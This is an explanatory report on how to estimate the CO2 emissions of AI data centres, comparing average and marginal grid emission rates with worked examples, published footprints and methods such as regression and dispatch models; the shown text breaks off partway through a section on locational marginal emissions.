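# Marginal and average emissions accounting for AI data centres

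## How grids meet new demand, and what average and marginal emissions mean

An AI data centre is a building full of computer servers with specialised chips that train and run AI models. A minority of sites have their own gas plants, but the rest burn fuel only in backup generators. The carbon dioxide from their electricity use comes from power plants that also supply millions of other users, so estimating one data centre's emissions requires a way to link its electricity use to those plants. There are two main methods. Average accounting gives the data centre a proportional share of everything the grid emits. Marginal accounting estimates how much more the grid emits because the data centre is there. The two figures often differ by a factor of two or more, in either direction, because of how a grid meets demand.

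### Power, energy and the order in which plants run

Power is the rate at which energy is generated or used, measured in watts. Energy is power sustained over time, as the *Energy Markets Primer* (2024) explains. A plant running at 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) for one hour generates 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. US power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

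Emissions accounts multiply megawatt-hours by tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. News about data centres mostly gives megawatts, and converting these to megawatt-hours requires knowing how much of that capacity is used over time. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres on average use only about half of the grid connection they ask for, because operators keep spare equipment and take machines down for maintenance. At that rate, a data centre with a 500 MW connection uses about 2.2 TWh a year, compared with 4.4 TWh if it used the full connection all the time.

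Power plants do not always run at full power either. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it would generate at full power in every hour. In 2025, US capacity factors were 91.0% for nuclear, 58.4% for natural gas, 48.7% for coal and 34.2% for wind, according to EIA figures quoted in North American Clean Energy's *Renewables are 30% of U.S. electrical generation*. For solar panels, SUN DAY (2026), a group that campaigns for renewable energy, cites EIA's 2024 figure of 23.2%. A constant 100 MW load therefore uses as much electricity in a year as roughly 110 MW of nuclear, 290 MW of wind or 430 MW of solar capacity generates, though the solar farm generates nothing at night.

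Wind and solar farms have low numbers in that list because of the weather, while gas and coal plants have them largely because, in many hours, nobody needs their full output. A new user usually draws on this idle gas and coal capacity.

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a grid operator balances the two within a grid region. PJM, for example, operates the grid in a region that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. The hour-by-hour choice of which plants run is called dispatch. In much of the United States, plant owners submit offers, and the operator accepts the cheapest first and works upward until supply meets demand (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2022). The relevant cost is that of running the plant, mainly fuel, and excludes the cost of building it. EIA's *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012) calls this variable operating cost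 a key factor in the dispatch order.

Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, so their running costs are close to zero, as the Washington think tank R Street Institute notes, and grid operators use them first. Nuclear fuel is also cheap, and reactors have long minimum run times, so utilities schedule them days or weeks ahead, according to LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities*. PJM lists nuclear and large coal plants as the ones that normally run around the clock. When a data centre switches on, the wind farms and reactors are therefore usually generating all they can already. The extra electricity comes from a plant with higher running costs and spare capacity, very often one that burns gas. Analysts call this the marginal plant.

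The marginal plant can differ from one part of a region to another because power lines have limits. If a full line keeps the cheapest available plant from supplying a new user, a costlier plant nearer that user runs instead. On some sunny or windy days, there is more clean power than the grid can take, so operators reduce output from wind or solar farms. Extra demand at those times can run on power that would otherwise be wasted.

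*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) gives California as an example of very low marginal emissions, because at midday in early March 2026 solar supplied around 60% of its electricity and gas only about 3%. That mix is weak evidence, since marginal emissions depend on which plants increase output when demand rises. If those are the few gas plants still running, the next megawatt-hour comes from gas even in that hour. The extra power is nearly free of emissions only if solar farms are holding back output and the lines can carry it.

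### Average and marginal rates on two small grids

Write E for the tonnes of CO2 that a grid region's power supply emits in an hour, G for the megawatt-hours supplied and D for the demand. The two rates are then

average emission rate = E / G

marginal emission rate = dE / dD

The average emissions rate is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. The marginal rate is a derivative, the change in emissions for a small change in demand. On a graph with electricity on the horizontal axis and emissions on the vertical axis, the average rate is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the grid's current point, while the marginal rate is the slope of the curve at that point, which can be different.

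A hypothetical grid has 1,000 MW of demand. Nuclear and wind supply 600 MW and emit nothing, while gas plants supply the other 400 MW and emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The grid therefore emits 160 tonnes an hour, an average of 0.16 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A new data centre then draws 100 MW. The reactors and wind farms are already producing all they can, so gas plants supply the extra power and emissions rise by 40 tonnes an hour. Multiplying the data centre's demand by the average rate would have given 16 tonnes an hour.

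The second grid also has 1,000 MW of demand, but coal plants supply 70% of it at 1.0 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas plants supply 30% at 0.4. The grid emits 820 tonnes an hour, an average rate of 0.82 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Coal is the cheaper fuel here, so the coal plants already run at full power and only the gas plants have spare capacity. The same data centre therefore again adds 40 tonnes an hour. Using the average rate would give 82 tonnes, about twice the actual increase.

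| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate before (t/MWh) | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Marginal rate (t/MWh) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Emissions added by 100 MW (t/hour) | 40 | 40 |
| Average rate after (t/MWh) | 0.182 | 0.782 |
| Data centre's share at the new average (t/hour) | 18.2 | 78.2 |
| Change in all other users' shares (t/hour) | +21.8 | −38.2 |

The bottom rows show how the difference is assigned to the data centre's neighbours. On the first grid, the data centre raises the average, and more than half of the added 40 tonnes is counted in the accounts of neighbours who have changed nothing. On the second grid, the neighbours' accounted emissions fall, because gas power meets the new demand and reduces coal's share of the mix. In general, each extra megawatt-hour moves the average toward the marginal rate by (marginal − average) / G.

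A change in fuel prices can reverse this without anyone building a plant. Suppose the second grid has 700 MW of coal plants and 450 MW of gas plants, and gas becomes cheaper than coal. The operator now runs all the gas plants first and meets the remaining 550 MW of demand with coal. The average rate falls from 0.82 to 0.73, but the marginal rate rises from 0.4 to 1.0 because the plants with room to spare now burn coal. EIA showed a similar reordering in the southeastern United States between 2010 and 2012, when some gas units moved ahead of some coal units in the dispatch order as the prices of the two fuels shifted.

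Real marginal rates cover a similar range. Huang and colleagues put them at about 0.4 to 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) on gas-dominated grids and often above 0.7 to 0.9 on coal-dominated ones. They report that the rate within one region can vary two- to fourfold between seasons, or even between neighbouring hours. In their example, one megawatt of AI equipment at 90% utilisation uses 21.6 MWh a day. This adds 17.3 tonnes of CO2 a day if coal is on the margin at 0.8 tonnes per MWh, 10.8 tonnes if gas is on the margin at 0.5, and just over 2 tonnes on a grid with a marginal rate of 0.1.

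The marginal rate is also a derivative, so it describes small changes in demand, and some data centres are large enough to change the rate itself. Suppose the first grid has 200 MW of spare capacity in efficient gas plants, which emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and after that can only use old ones, which emit 0.6. A 100 MW data centre still adds 40 tonnes an hour. A 500 MW campus uses up the efficient plants and takes 300 MW from the old ones, adding 80 + 180 = 260 tonnes an hour, or 0.52 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The marginal rate on the day before the campus opened would have understated its effect by almost a quarter.

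### Short run and long run

The short-run marginal emission rate is the change in emissions per extra megawatt-hour of demand while the set of power plants stays the same. Most people mean this rate when they say "marginal emissions" without a qualifier. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, add "short-run" to make clear that the rate leaves out changes in the set of plants. Demand that lasts gives companies a reason to build plants or keep old ones open. The long-run marginal emission rate is the change in emissions per extra megawatt-hour of lasting demand after companies have built and closed plants in response.

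The long-run rate can vary widely, depending on which plants are built or kept open to meet the new demand. Suppose the data centre on the first grid stays for twenty years. If companies respond with wind farms that supply 60 of its 100 MW, and gas supplies the other 40, the long-run rate is 0.16. If they respond with gas alone, it stays near 0.4. If the new demand keeps open a coal plant that was about to close, it could be near 1.0. In the wind case, the long-run rate happens to equal the old average because the new supply has the same mix as the old. Gagnon and Cole make the same point about real grids, that the average can predict the effect of new demand very well if the plants that serve it resemble the existing fleet, but that this resemblance isn't guaranteed.

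The choice between short-run and long-run marginal rates depends on how large the load is and how long it lasts. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods*, a study of machines that remove CO2 from the air, gives extra air conditioning on a hot day as the typical case for a short-run rate. That demand is too brief to lead to a new power plant. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions Driven by Vehicle Electrification* likewise accepts short-run rates where an existing plant can increase its output, but finds them less suitable where the added demand is large or leads to construction. Given how far ahead utilities plan, Gagnon and Cole think that about five years of added demand is enough to call for long-run rates in most of the United States, a threshold that data centres built to run for decades far exceed.

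A long-run rate is harder to estimate than a short-run one. Operators' records can give some idea of which plants increased their output on a given day, but a long-run rate requires projecting fuel prices, construction costs and policy years ahead, and it is only as good as that projection.

### Dividing emissions up and estimating a change

Behind the rates there are two kinds of accounting, and they answer different questions. Attributional accounting asks how to divide the emissions that occurred among the users of electricity, so that the shares add up to the total. Consequential accounting asks how total emissions differ because of a decision, compared with what would have happened without it. The second approach is the younger one, at least by name: *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* traces it to a 1993 argument by Weidema that life-cycle studies of products should reflect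 the actual consequences of acting on their results. (The terms are still moving. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute (2025), which trains emissions accountants, now writes "allocational" for attributional.)

The average rate is the natural one for dividing a grid's emissions among its users. Assigning every user on the first grid 0.16 tonnes per megawatt-hour gives a total of 160 tonnes, which is what the plants emitted. Using the marginal rate of 0.4 gives 400 tonnes, most of which were never emitted. On the second grid, the marginal rate would leave more than half of the actual emissions unassigned. Marginal rates also don't distinguish new users from existing ones. If a steelworks that had been on the first grid for fifty years cut its demand by 100 MW, emissions would fall by the same 40 tonnes an hour that the data centre added. The same cut by any other user would have the same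 effect, so marginal rates cannot settle which user is responsible for which part of the total.

Marginal emissions are a better guide to decisions than average emissions, because a company's reported emissions can fall without an equal fall in total emissions. *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) gives an example from Scottish whisky. Distillers began to burn their leftover grain in place of fossil fuel, and their reported emissions fell. But farmers had been feeding that grain to livestock and now had to buy more soy meal, and growing soy contributes to deforestation in some of the countries that export it. The distillers' accounts don't include these effects. *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025), from GHG Protocol, whose standards companies use to report emissions, describes a factory that installs solar panels on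 its site and reports lower emissions. If the grid already has a lot of solar power, the new panels may mostly cut the output of existing ones.

Brander recommends using attributional accounts for carbon budgets and tracking targets, and consequential estimates to check any action meant to cut emissions. That seems right, though he acknowledges a weakness in consequential estimates, which measure change against a baseline that nobody can observe. When a reader pointed out that the grain might otherwise have rotted and given off methane, Brander agreed that burning it would in that case have avoided those emissions.

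The baseline problem applies to data centres too. Suppose a company will build one 100 MW site and has to choose between the two small grids. Using each grid's average emissions rate after the site is connected, the first grid looks better by 60 tonnes an hour. Measured by the change in emissions, the choice makes no difference in the short run, because the site adds 40 tonnes an hour on either grid. If the alternative is not to build, the effect of building is 40 tonnes an hour. All three figures are arithmetically correct, and which one is relevant depends on the decision the company is making.

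### How much electricity is at stake

Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure repeated in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The laboratory's June 2026 update (Smith and colleagues) revised the earlier years slightly downward and put 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7%. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, forecasts 9% to 17%, a range about 60% higher than EPRI's previous one.

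The agreement gives both estimates some support because they use different methods. The laboratory starts from shipments of chips and servers, while EPRI starts from projects that developers are building or have announced. Both estimates could still be too high if the boom stalls. The totals also cover all data centres, and AI accounted for an estimated 15% to 25% of their electricity use at the start of 2026, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

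Data centres use a smaller share of electricity worldwide. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025 and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global demand. But their demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

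Although data centres' global share is only 3%, the choice between average and marginal emission rates matters on the grids where they are built. A single new data centre can need 100 to 1,000 MW, as much as 80,000 to 800,000 homes. Data centres also cluster. In Virginia they already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity, and EPRI thinks the share could reach 41% to 59% by 2030. Electric cars and heat pumps add demand too, but Huang and colleagues point out that those loads are spread over many users and follow the weather and people's habits. A data centre drawing a steady 1,000 MW uses 8.76 TWh a year, which comes to 1.4 million tonnes of CO2 at the first small grid's average rate and 3.5 million at its marginal rate.

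A data centre that runs day and night uses electricity when marginal emissions are high as well as when they are low, unless its operator can move some of the computing. An electric car, by contrast, can charge at noon, when the marginal plant may be a solar farm with spare output.

Developers can build a data centre in a few years, whereas power plants and transmission lines often take many, according to EPRI. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* modelled US data-centre demand growing about 30% faster through 2030 than the firm had previously assumed. Very little additional capacity could be built in time, so existing gas and coal plants ran harder and met 55% to 85% of the extra demand. New plants made up much of the response only by 2035. A data centre that opens in 2027 may therefore spend its first years on the short-run margin and most of its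 life on a grid partly rebuilt in response to its demand, so a single emissions rate would not describe both periods.

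## Footprints calculated from the average grid mix

Most published carbon footprints of data centres and AI models use a single emission rate, the average for one region and one year.

electricity used (MWh) = capacity (MW) × 8,760 hours × utilisation

emissions (tonnes) = electricity used × average emission rate

Utilisation is the share of its full capacity that a site draws on average over the year.

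### From megawatts to tonnes

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 403 hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies, for May 2024 to April 2025. The average site could draw up to 39.9 MW, including cooling. At the study's central utilisation of 0.58, it would use 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58, or about 203,000 MWh a year. At the average emission rate of 0.545 tonnes per MWh (545 grams per kilowatt-hour), its share of emissions would be about 110,000 tonnes.

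For capacity, the team started from a commercial list of 675 sites. They compared the addresses with building outlines and aerial photographs, and kept the 403 sites whose buildings they could identify and measure. The list gave the capacity of 397 of these, and a statistical model based on floor area, climate and region filled in the other six. Leaving those six out changes the totals by only about 1%. The missing sites matter more. By the team's own comparison with IEA figures, their sample covers somewhere between 56% and 82% of the electricity that US hyperscale sites use. (An earlier version, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), covered 2,132 data centres.)

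Utilisation is harder to estimate because operators rarely publish their meter readings. Guidi and colleagues used four scenarios: 0.48, 0.58, 0.663 and 0.70. The 0.663 comes from Lawrence Berkeley data on servers, which run at full power 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power when idle (0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663). But operators size a site's electrical equipment for the hottest days and add a margin, so the whole site uses a smaller fraction of its capacity than the servers do of theirs. The 0.70 scenario allows for sites that mostly train AI models. The team checked the central 0.58 against a separate estimate based on typical cooling loads in different climates, which gave 0.59. However, that close agreement depends on assuming a 30% margin of spare capacity. With a 20% margin, the estimate is 0.64.

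To calculate the emission rate, the team assigned each site's electricity to all the power plants in its grid region, in proportion to what each plant generated over the year. They counted a plant that generated 10% of the region's electricity as supplying 10% of the data centre's load. This method gives the region's average emission rate. If plant j generated Gj and emitted Ej, and the region's totals are G and E, the data centre's rate is the sum of (Gj / G) × (Ej / Gj) over all plants, which equals E / G.

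The study estimates that the sites use 68 to 99 TWh of electricity (central estimate 82 TWh), or 1.5% to 2.2% of US consumption, and emit 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2 (central estimate 45 million). Virginia has 142 of the sites and accounts for about a quarter of their electricity use. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together account for more than half. The sites' average emissions rate is 0.545 kg of CO2 per kWh, about 48% above the national average of 0.370 that the study uses for comparison.

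### Does location explain the 48% gap?

Guidi and colleagues attribute the gap to location, since about 90% of the electricity use is in grid regions that they rate as dirtier than the national average. Location can have an effect that large. State averages in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) range from 0.02 tonnes per MWh in Vermont to 0.89 in West Virginia. The same 39.9 MW site would have a footprint of about 4,000 tonnes a year in Vermont and 180,000 in West Virginia.

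But the study's own fuel mix doesn't fit this explanation. Coal supplies 15.2% of the electricity it assigns to data centres and gas supplies 38.2%, compared with 16.1% and 43.2% in EPA's national figures for the same year. A mix with less coal and gas than the national mix should have a lower emission rate, but the study's rate is about 50% higher.

The most likely explanation is that the study divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone. An average rate should divide them by all electricity generated, including nuclear, wind and hydropower. The study's methods section calls the regional rates "combustion" intensities, and its rate for Texas is consistent with this explanation. EPA's average for ERCOT, the grid that covers most of the state, is 0.333 tonnes per MWh, and fossil fuels supply 62.7% of its power. Dividing 0.333 by 0.627 gives 0.531 tonnes per MWh of fossil generation,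 close to the study's rate of 0.535.

The same division for the whole country gives 0.577, so on a like-for-like basis the data centres would be slightly below the national rate. Multiplying the study's 0.545 by its fossil share of 53.9% gives a rough corrected rate of about 0.29 tonnes per MWh. The central total would then fall from 45 million tonnes to about 24 million, and the range to roughly 20 to 29 million. The uncorrected 0.545 may still be useful for estimating marginal emissions. Fuel-burning plants are usually the ones that can increase output, so the figure is closer to a typical short-run marginal rate than to an average one.

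Other figures for PJM, the region with the most data centres, also suggest that the study's rates are too high to be averages. The study uses 0.535 for PJM. The *Bi-Annual Environmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) from AEP Energy, an electricity retailer, draws on PJM's own tracking data and gives the equivalent of 0.350 for 2025. A worked example in Naden's *Locational Marginal Emission Rates* uses 0.368.

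Even with the right denominator, calculating an average requires choosing how large an area to include. The table applies four rates to the 21 TWh that the study estimates for Virginia's data centres.

| Rate applied to Virginia's data centres | t/MWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| State average (EPA) | 0.244 | 5.1 |
| Virginia/Carolina subregion average (EPA) | 0.269 | 5.7 |
| PJM average for 2025 (AEP Energy) | 0.350 | 7.4 |
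| Guidi and colleagues, as published | 0.535 | 11.5 |

The PJM average is probably the best of these, because Virginia's data centres draw on plants well beyond the state line. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than two, while moving from the lowest to the highest utilisation scenario changes the result by less than half.

Guidi and colleagues list further limits. They cannot separate AI from other computing, because operators don't disclose what each site does. Annual averages don't show whether cooling loads peak when the grid is dirtier or cleaner than usual. EPA's data may not fully cover generators on customers' own premises. The grid data are from 2023, at least a year older than the data-centre list, though using 2022 data instead raises the total by only about 3%.

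### Footprints per query and per training run

The same calculation can be applied to a single query. The most detailed footprint per query for a commercial product comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Google team measured the electricity used by the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, excluding model training. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, supporting processors and memory for 0.06, and idle spare machines and building overheads such as cooling for 0.02 each.

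Google's published footprint for this prompt is 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases. Google calculated the electricity part with a rate of 0.094 tonnes per MWh, which accounts for the clean power it buys. The average for the grids that supply its data centres was 0.345 tonnes per MWh. The next table shows the footprint recalculated with that average, and with the marginal rates of 0.5 for gas and 0.8 for coal from Huang, Deb and Zareipour's example. The last column adds Google's 0.010 grams for sources other than electricity, such as making the hardware.

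| Rate applied to 0.24 Wh | t/MWh | Electricity (g) | Total (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rate after clean power purchases | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Average of the local grids | 0.345 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Gas on the margin | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coal on the margin | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All of these amounts are tiny, but they differ by a factor of six. Elsworth and colleagues focus largely on what to measure, and show that counting only the AI chips at the most efficient sites would cut the energy figure from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours, a factor of 2.4. Replacing Google's emission rate with the local grid average changes the electricity emissions by a factor of 3.7. The choice of emission rate matters much less for the trend. Google reports that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in a year, mostly because energy use fell 33-fold.

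Multiplying the median of 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would underestimate total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues point out that a small share of prompts, such as those with very long outputs, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The 0.24 figure also includes an average share of the energy used by spare machines in the data centre. One more prompt doesn't switch on another spare machine, though a lasting rise in prompts eventually does.

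Comparing the emissions of different models can be misleading when the calculations use different emission rates. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement of BLOOM, an open language model, at 4 watt-hours and 1.5 grams of emissions per prompt, which implies a rate of about 0.375 tonnes per MWh. BLOOM used 17 times as much energy per prompt as Gemini, but its electricity emissions were about 65 times as high. The emissions ratio is larger because the Gemini figure uses a rate a quarter as large.

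Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a much larger figure, 1.14 grams for a 400-token reply (about a page of text) from the French company's assistant. Mistral calls this a "marginal" impact, meaning the impact of one more reply rather than of training the model, but it calculates the electricity part from the average emission rates of the local grids. The company gives a figure of 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for training its Mistral Large 2 model and 18 months of use, including the manufacture of servers. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the study, warns that data on hardware manufacturing are scarce.

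Nobody outside Mistral can recalculate these results with another rate, because the company published neither the kilowatt-hours nor the rates it used. Training and running the model account for 85.5% of the total, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. If all of that came from electricity, doubling the emission rate would add about 17,400 tonnes, which is a rough upper limit. Readers can apply any rate to a bare energy figure, such as the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT prompt in 2025, though he did not explain what it covered.

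A training footprint also depends on which computing runs the developer counts. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a study of the speech model Moshi, includes failed runs, debugging and early experiments as well as the final training, so the emission rate applies to all of them. For a model that takes 50,000 MWh to create, moving the work from the second small grid to the first would cut the published footprint from 41,000 tonnes to 8,000 at average rates. At the short-run marginal rate, the footprint would be 20,000 tonnes on either grid.

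### Why the shares should add up

Suppose the first small grid has ten users, each drawing 100 MW. At the average rate, each user's footprint is 16 tonnes an hour, and the ten footprints add up to the 160 tonnes the gas plants emit. At the marginal rate, each footprint is 40 tonnes an hour and the total is 400.

The 40 tonnes is still the correct saving when one user leaves, but only for the first four to leave. The gas plants supply 400 of the 1,000 MW, so after four departures they are all off. The other six users are then running on nuclear and wind, and their leaving would save nothing. Each user's 40 tonnes assumes that the other nine stay, so the ten figures can't be added together.

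Assigning emissions by order of arrival, with none for the first six users and 40 tonnes for each of the last four, would also give the right total. But a hospital that opened last year would then get 40 tonnes and a smelter from 1960 would get none, for the same amount of electricity in the same hour. If the order were random, each user would have a four-in-ten chance of being among the last four, so its expected share would be 0.4 × 40 = 16 tonnes, the same as under the average rate. AI data centres are often the newest large users on a grid, so a rule based on order of arrival would assign emissions mostly to them, although older users who keep running do just as much to keep the gas plants on.

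Outsiders can also check an average. EPA publishes the emissions and generation of individual US power plants and adds them up by state and grid region. Anyone can use those tables and simple division to see that something is wrong with the 0.545 figure. Critics doubt that anyone can verify a marginal rate in the same way.

More than one average is additive, though, so additivity alone does not determine which to use. The state, subregion and PJM averages in the Virginia table would each divide all of the emissions in their area among its users, but the highest average is more than 40% above the lowest.

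The bigger difficulty is that a correct share of past emissions doesn't measure what a new data centre will add. On the first small grid, the new data centre's share was less than half of what it added. Oregon, which has 56 of the 403 hyperscale sites, may be a real case of this. EPA's average for the state is only 0.165 tonnes per MWh, largely because hydropower supplies 43% of its generation. A new data centre doesn't increase hydropower output, so the extra electricity has to come from elsewhere, and gas plants, which supply 38% of the state's generation, are the obvious candidates. If they meet all of the new demand at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, a steady 100 MW load adds about 350,000 tonnes a year, while its share at the state average is about 145,000. Guidi and colleagues accept the general point and recommend consequential methods for decisions about where and when to run a new data centre,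 but they leave those methods to future research.

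## Methods for estimating which existing plants respond

The marginal emissions rate depends on the difference between what each plant generated and what it would have generated without the data centre. Grid operators know only the first amount, so analysts estimate the rate from past changes in output and emissions, or with a computer model of dispatch, which may or may not include the power lines. All of these methods give short-run rates, which assume a fixed set of plants.

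### Regression on past hours

Regression fits a line through many past observations. Here the observations are the changes in emissions and generation from one hour to the next:

ΔE = a + b × ΔG + error

The linear regression ΔE = a + bΔG relates the change in a region's emissions in tonnes (ΔE) to the change in generation or, in some versions, demand in megawatt-hours (ΔG). The constant is a, and the slope b is the estimated marginal emission rate. Hawkes used this kind of regression in 2010 (Ben Amor, Sgarciu and colleagues, *Advanced Models for Hourly Marginal CO2 Emission Factor Estimation*, 2024), and Siler-Evans and colleagues published regression-based rates for the United States in 2012. US data suit the method well because the EPA requires fossil-fuelled plants larger than 25 MW to report hourly emissions.

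Estimating a sensible slope requires many hours of data. Suppose only gas plants respond to demand on some grid, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. In one hour, demand rises by 100 MW and solar output rises by 60 MW. Gas covers the remaining 40 MW, and emissions rise by 16 tonnes an hour. Dividing 16 by 100 gives 0.16 tonnes per megawatt-hour, although gas would have met any extra demand at 0.4. In the next hour, demand rises by only 5 MW, but wind output falls by 50 MW. Gas output rises by 55 MW, emissions rise by 22 tonnes an hour, and the same division gives 4.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, several times the rate of any coal plant. WattTime, a nonprofit that supplies marginal emissions data, stopped using hour-by-hour division in 2014, according to its *Marginal Emissions Modeling* (2022).

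Analysts reduce the problem by grouping hours with similar conditions and fitting a separate line to each group. *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025), for example, applies the Siler-Evans method to 2023 data to produce a rate for each large US grid operator by month and hour of day. WattTime considers such grouped regressions fairly accurate in general. They are still inaccurate where solar or wind output correlates with demand within a group, which happens more often as renewable capacity grows.

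Another remedy is to compare emissions with power plant output instead of demand. In the solar example, gas output rose by 40 MW and emissions by 16 tonnes, which gives the correct 0.4. Ben Amor and colleagues use the output of conventional plants for this reason. *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components* (2026) follows Holland and colleagues in using hourly generation instead of load.

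A slope fitted to fossil output gives the emissions per extra megawatt-hour of fossil power. This equals the emissions per extra megawatt-hour of demand only if fossil plants meet all of the extra demand. When a solar farm is holding back output and could meet the extra demand instead, the true rate is zero, but the regression still gives 0.4. EPA's hourly data don't cover solar and wind farms, so a regression on those data alone cannot identify such hours.

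A single straight line also combines hours in which different fuels respond. In US data for 2019 to 2025, *State-dependent marginal emission factors* found separate gas-driven and coal-driven patterns that an ordinary linear regression does not show. Ben Amor and colleagues let the slope switch between three patterns, with a probability of moving from one to another each hour. In their projection for Germany in 2040, emissions barely respond to extra generation in one pattern and respond strongly in another. When the grid is in the low-emission pattern, it has an 86% chance of staying there for the next hour.

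For AI data centres, the bigger problem is that regressions are fitted to small, temporary changes in load. WattTime says its emissions rates suit a total change in load about as large as the typical hourly swing in a region's demand, which is often around 500 MW in a large US region. A single 1,000 MW campus is twice that size.

How long a load lasts also affects which plants respond. Suppose demand rises by 100 MW every morning, and the operator meets it with 70 MW from reservoirs and 30 MW from gas. Emissions rise by 12 tonnes an hour, so a regression on demand gives 0.12 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But the reservoirs hold a fixed amount of water for the year. If a new data centre draws 100 MW day and night, gas plants have to supply all of its electricity over the year, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The regression therefore underestimates the data centre's emissions, and more data would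 not fix this, because it already describes the response to the morning rise correctly.

### Dispatch models with and without the load

A dispatch model imitates the operator's choice of plants. In its simplest form, it finds the plant outputs that

minimise the sum of cᵢ × gᵢ

subject to: the sum of gᵢ = D, and 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Kᵢ

where plant i has running cost cᵢ, output gᵢ and capacity Kᵢ, and D is demand. The analyst solves the problem once for the existing demand and once with a new load L added, then compares the emissions:

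marginal rate for the load = [E(D + L) − E(D)] / L

The load L can be one megawatt or a thousand, so the model can in principle handle a large campus. It also works for a future grid that has no past data. Its inputs are each plant's capacity, fuel cost and emission rate, and many of these are estimates.

The simplest model, called a merit-order model, ranks plants from cheapest to most expensive. Ben Amor and colleagues note that it leaves out trade with other countries, the limits of power lines, plants that must run to supply heat, start-up costs and storage. Minimum output rules alone can change the result a lot. Suppose a grid's gas plants are running at 350 MW out of 400, and the next plant in line is a 250 MW coal plant that can't run below 100 MW. A data centre then adds 100 MW of demand. In a merit-order model, gas and coal supply 50 MW each. If gas emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour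 and coal emits 1.0, emissions rise by 20 + 50 = 70 tonnes an hour. But the coal plant has to generate at least 100 MW once it starts, so the gas plants stay at 350 MW and emissions rise by 100 tonnes an hour.

In *Dynamic locational marginal emissions via implicit differentiation* (2023), Fuentes Valenzuela, Degleris and colleagues modelled the western US grid in 2016, requiring any running coal plant to generate at least 40% of its capacity. To test the model, they multiplied its marginal emissions rate for each hour by the actual change in demand and compared the result with the actual change in emissions. The average error was 8.2% lower than that of an established merit-order model.

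That is a modest gain, but the test is one of the few that use measured emissions. It has the same limitation as the regressions, because it uses changes from one hour to the next rather than comparing the same hour with and without a data centre. A model could follow the daily ups and downs well and still miss the effect of a constant load.

Storage makes it even harder to treat each hour separately. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues give an example with two periods. A solar farm can generate far more than the grid needs in the first period and nothing in the second, and a battery stores just enough solar power to meet demand in the second. If that demand rises slightly, the operator can store more of the surplus solar power, so the marginal emissions rate is zero. An analyst who treats the battery's schedule as fixed would instead assume that a gas plant starts up. On a simulated western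 grid with 15 gigawatts of added batteries, the marginal rates with fixed and flexible schedules differed by an average of 28%.

Ben Amor and colleagues used a more complete model, covering Germany and its trade with the rest of Europe. They raised demand by one megawatt-hour in a single hour, solved the model again, and repeated this for every hour of the year. The German marginal emissions rate in 2020 ranged from zero to about 1 tonne per megawatt-hour. They then judged regressions against these results, and the regression with switching patterns came closer than the ordinary linear one.

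"Closer" here means closer to the benchmark, which is itself a model. The benchmark's electricity prices differed from real ones by an average of €9.55 per megawatt-hour in 2019 and €12.47 in 2020. Prices are a weak check on emissions because a coal plant and a gas plant can have almost the same running cost. A model may get the price nearly right with the wrong plant on the margin, and its emissions estimate may then be wrong by a factor of two.

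### Locational marginal emissions and full power lines

The third method adds the network. A node is a point where power enters or leaves it, such as a substation. The locational marginal emission rate at node n is the change in the whole grid's emissions when demand rises slightly at that node:

rate at n = sum over all plants of eᵢ × (dgᵢ / dDₙ)

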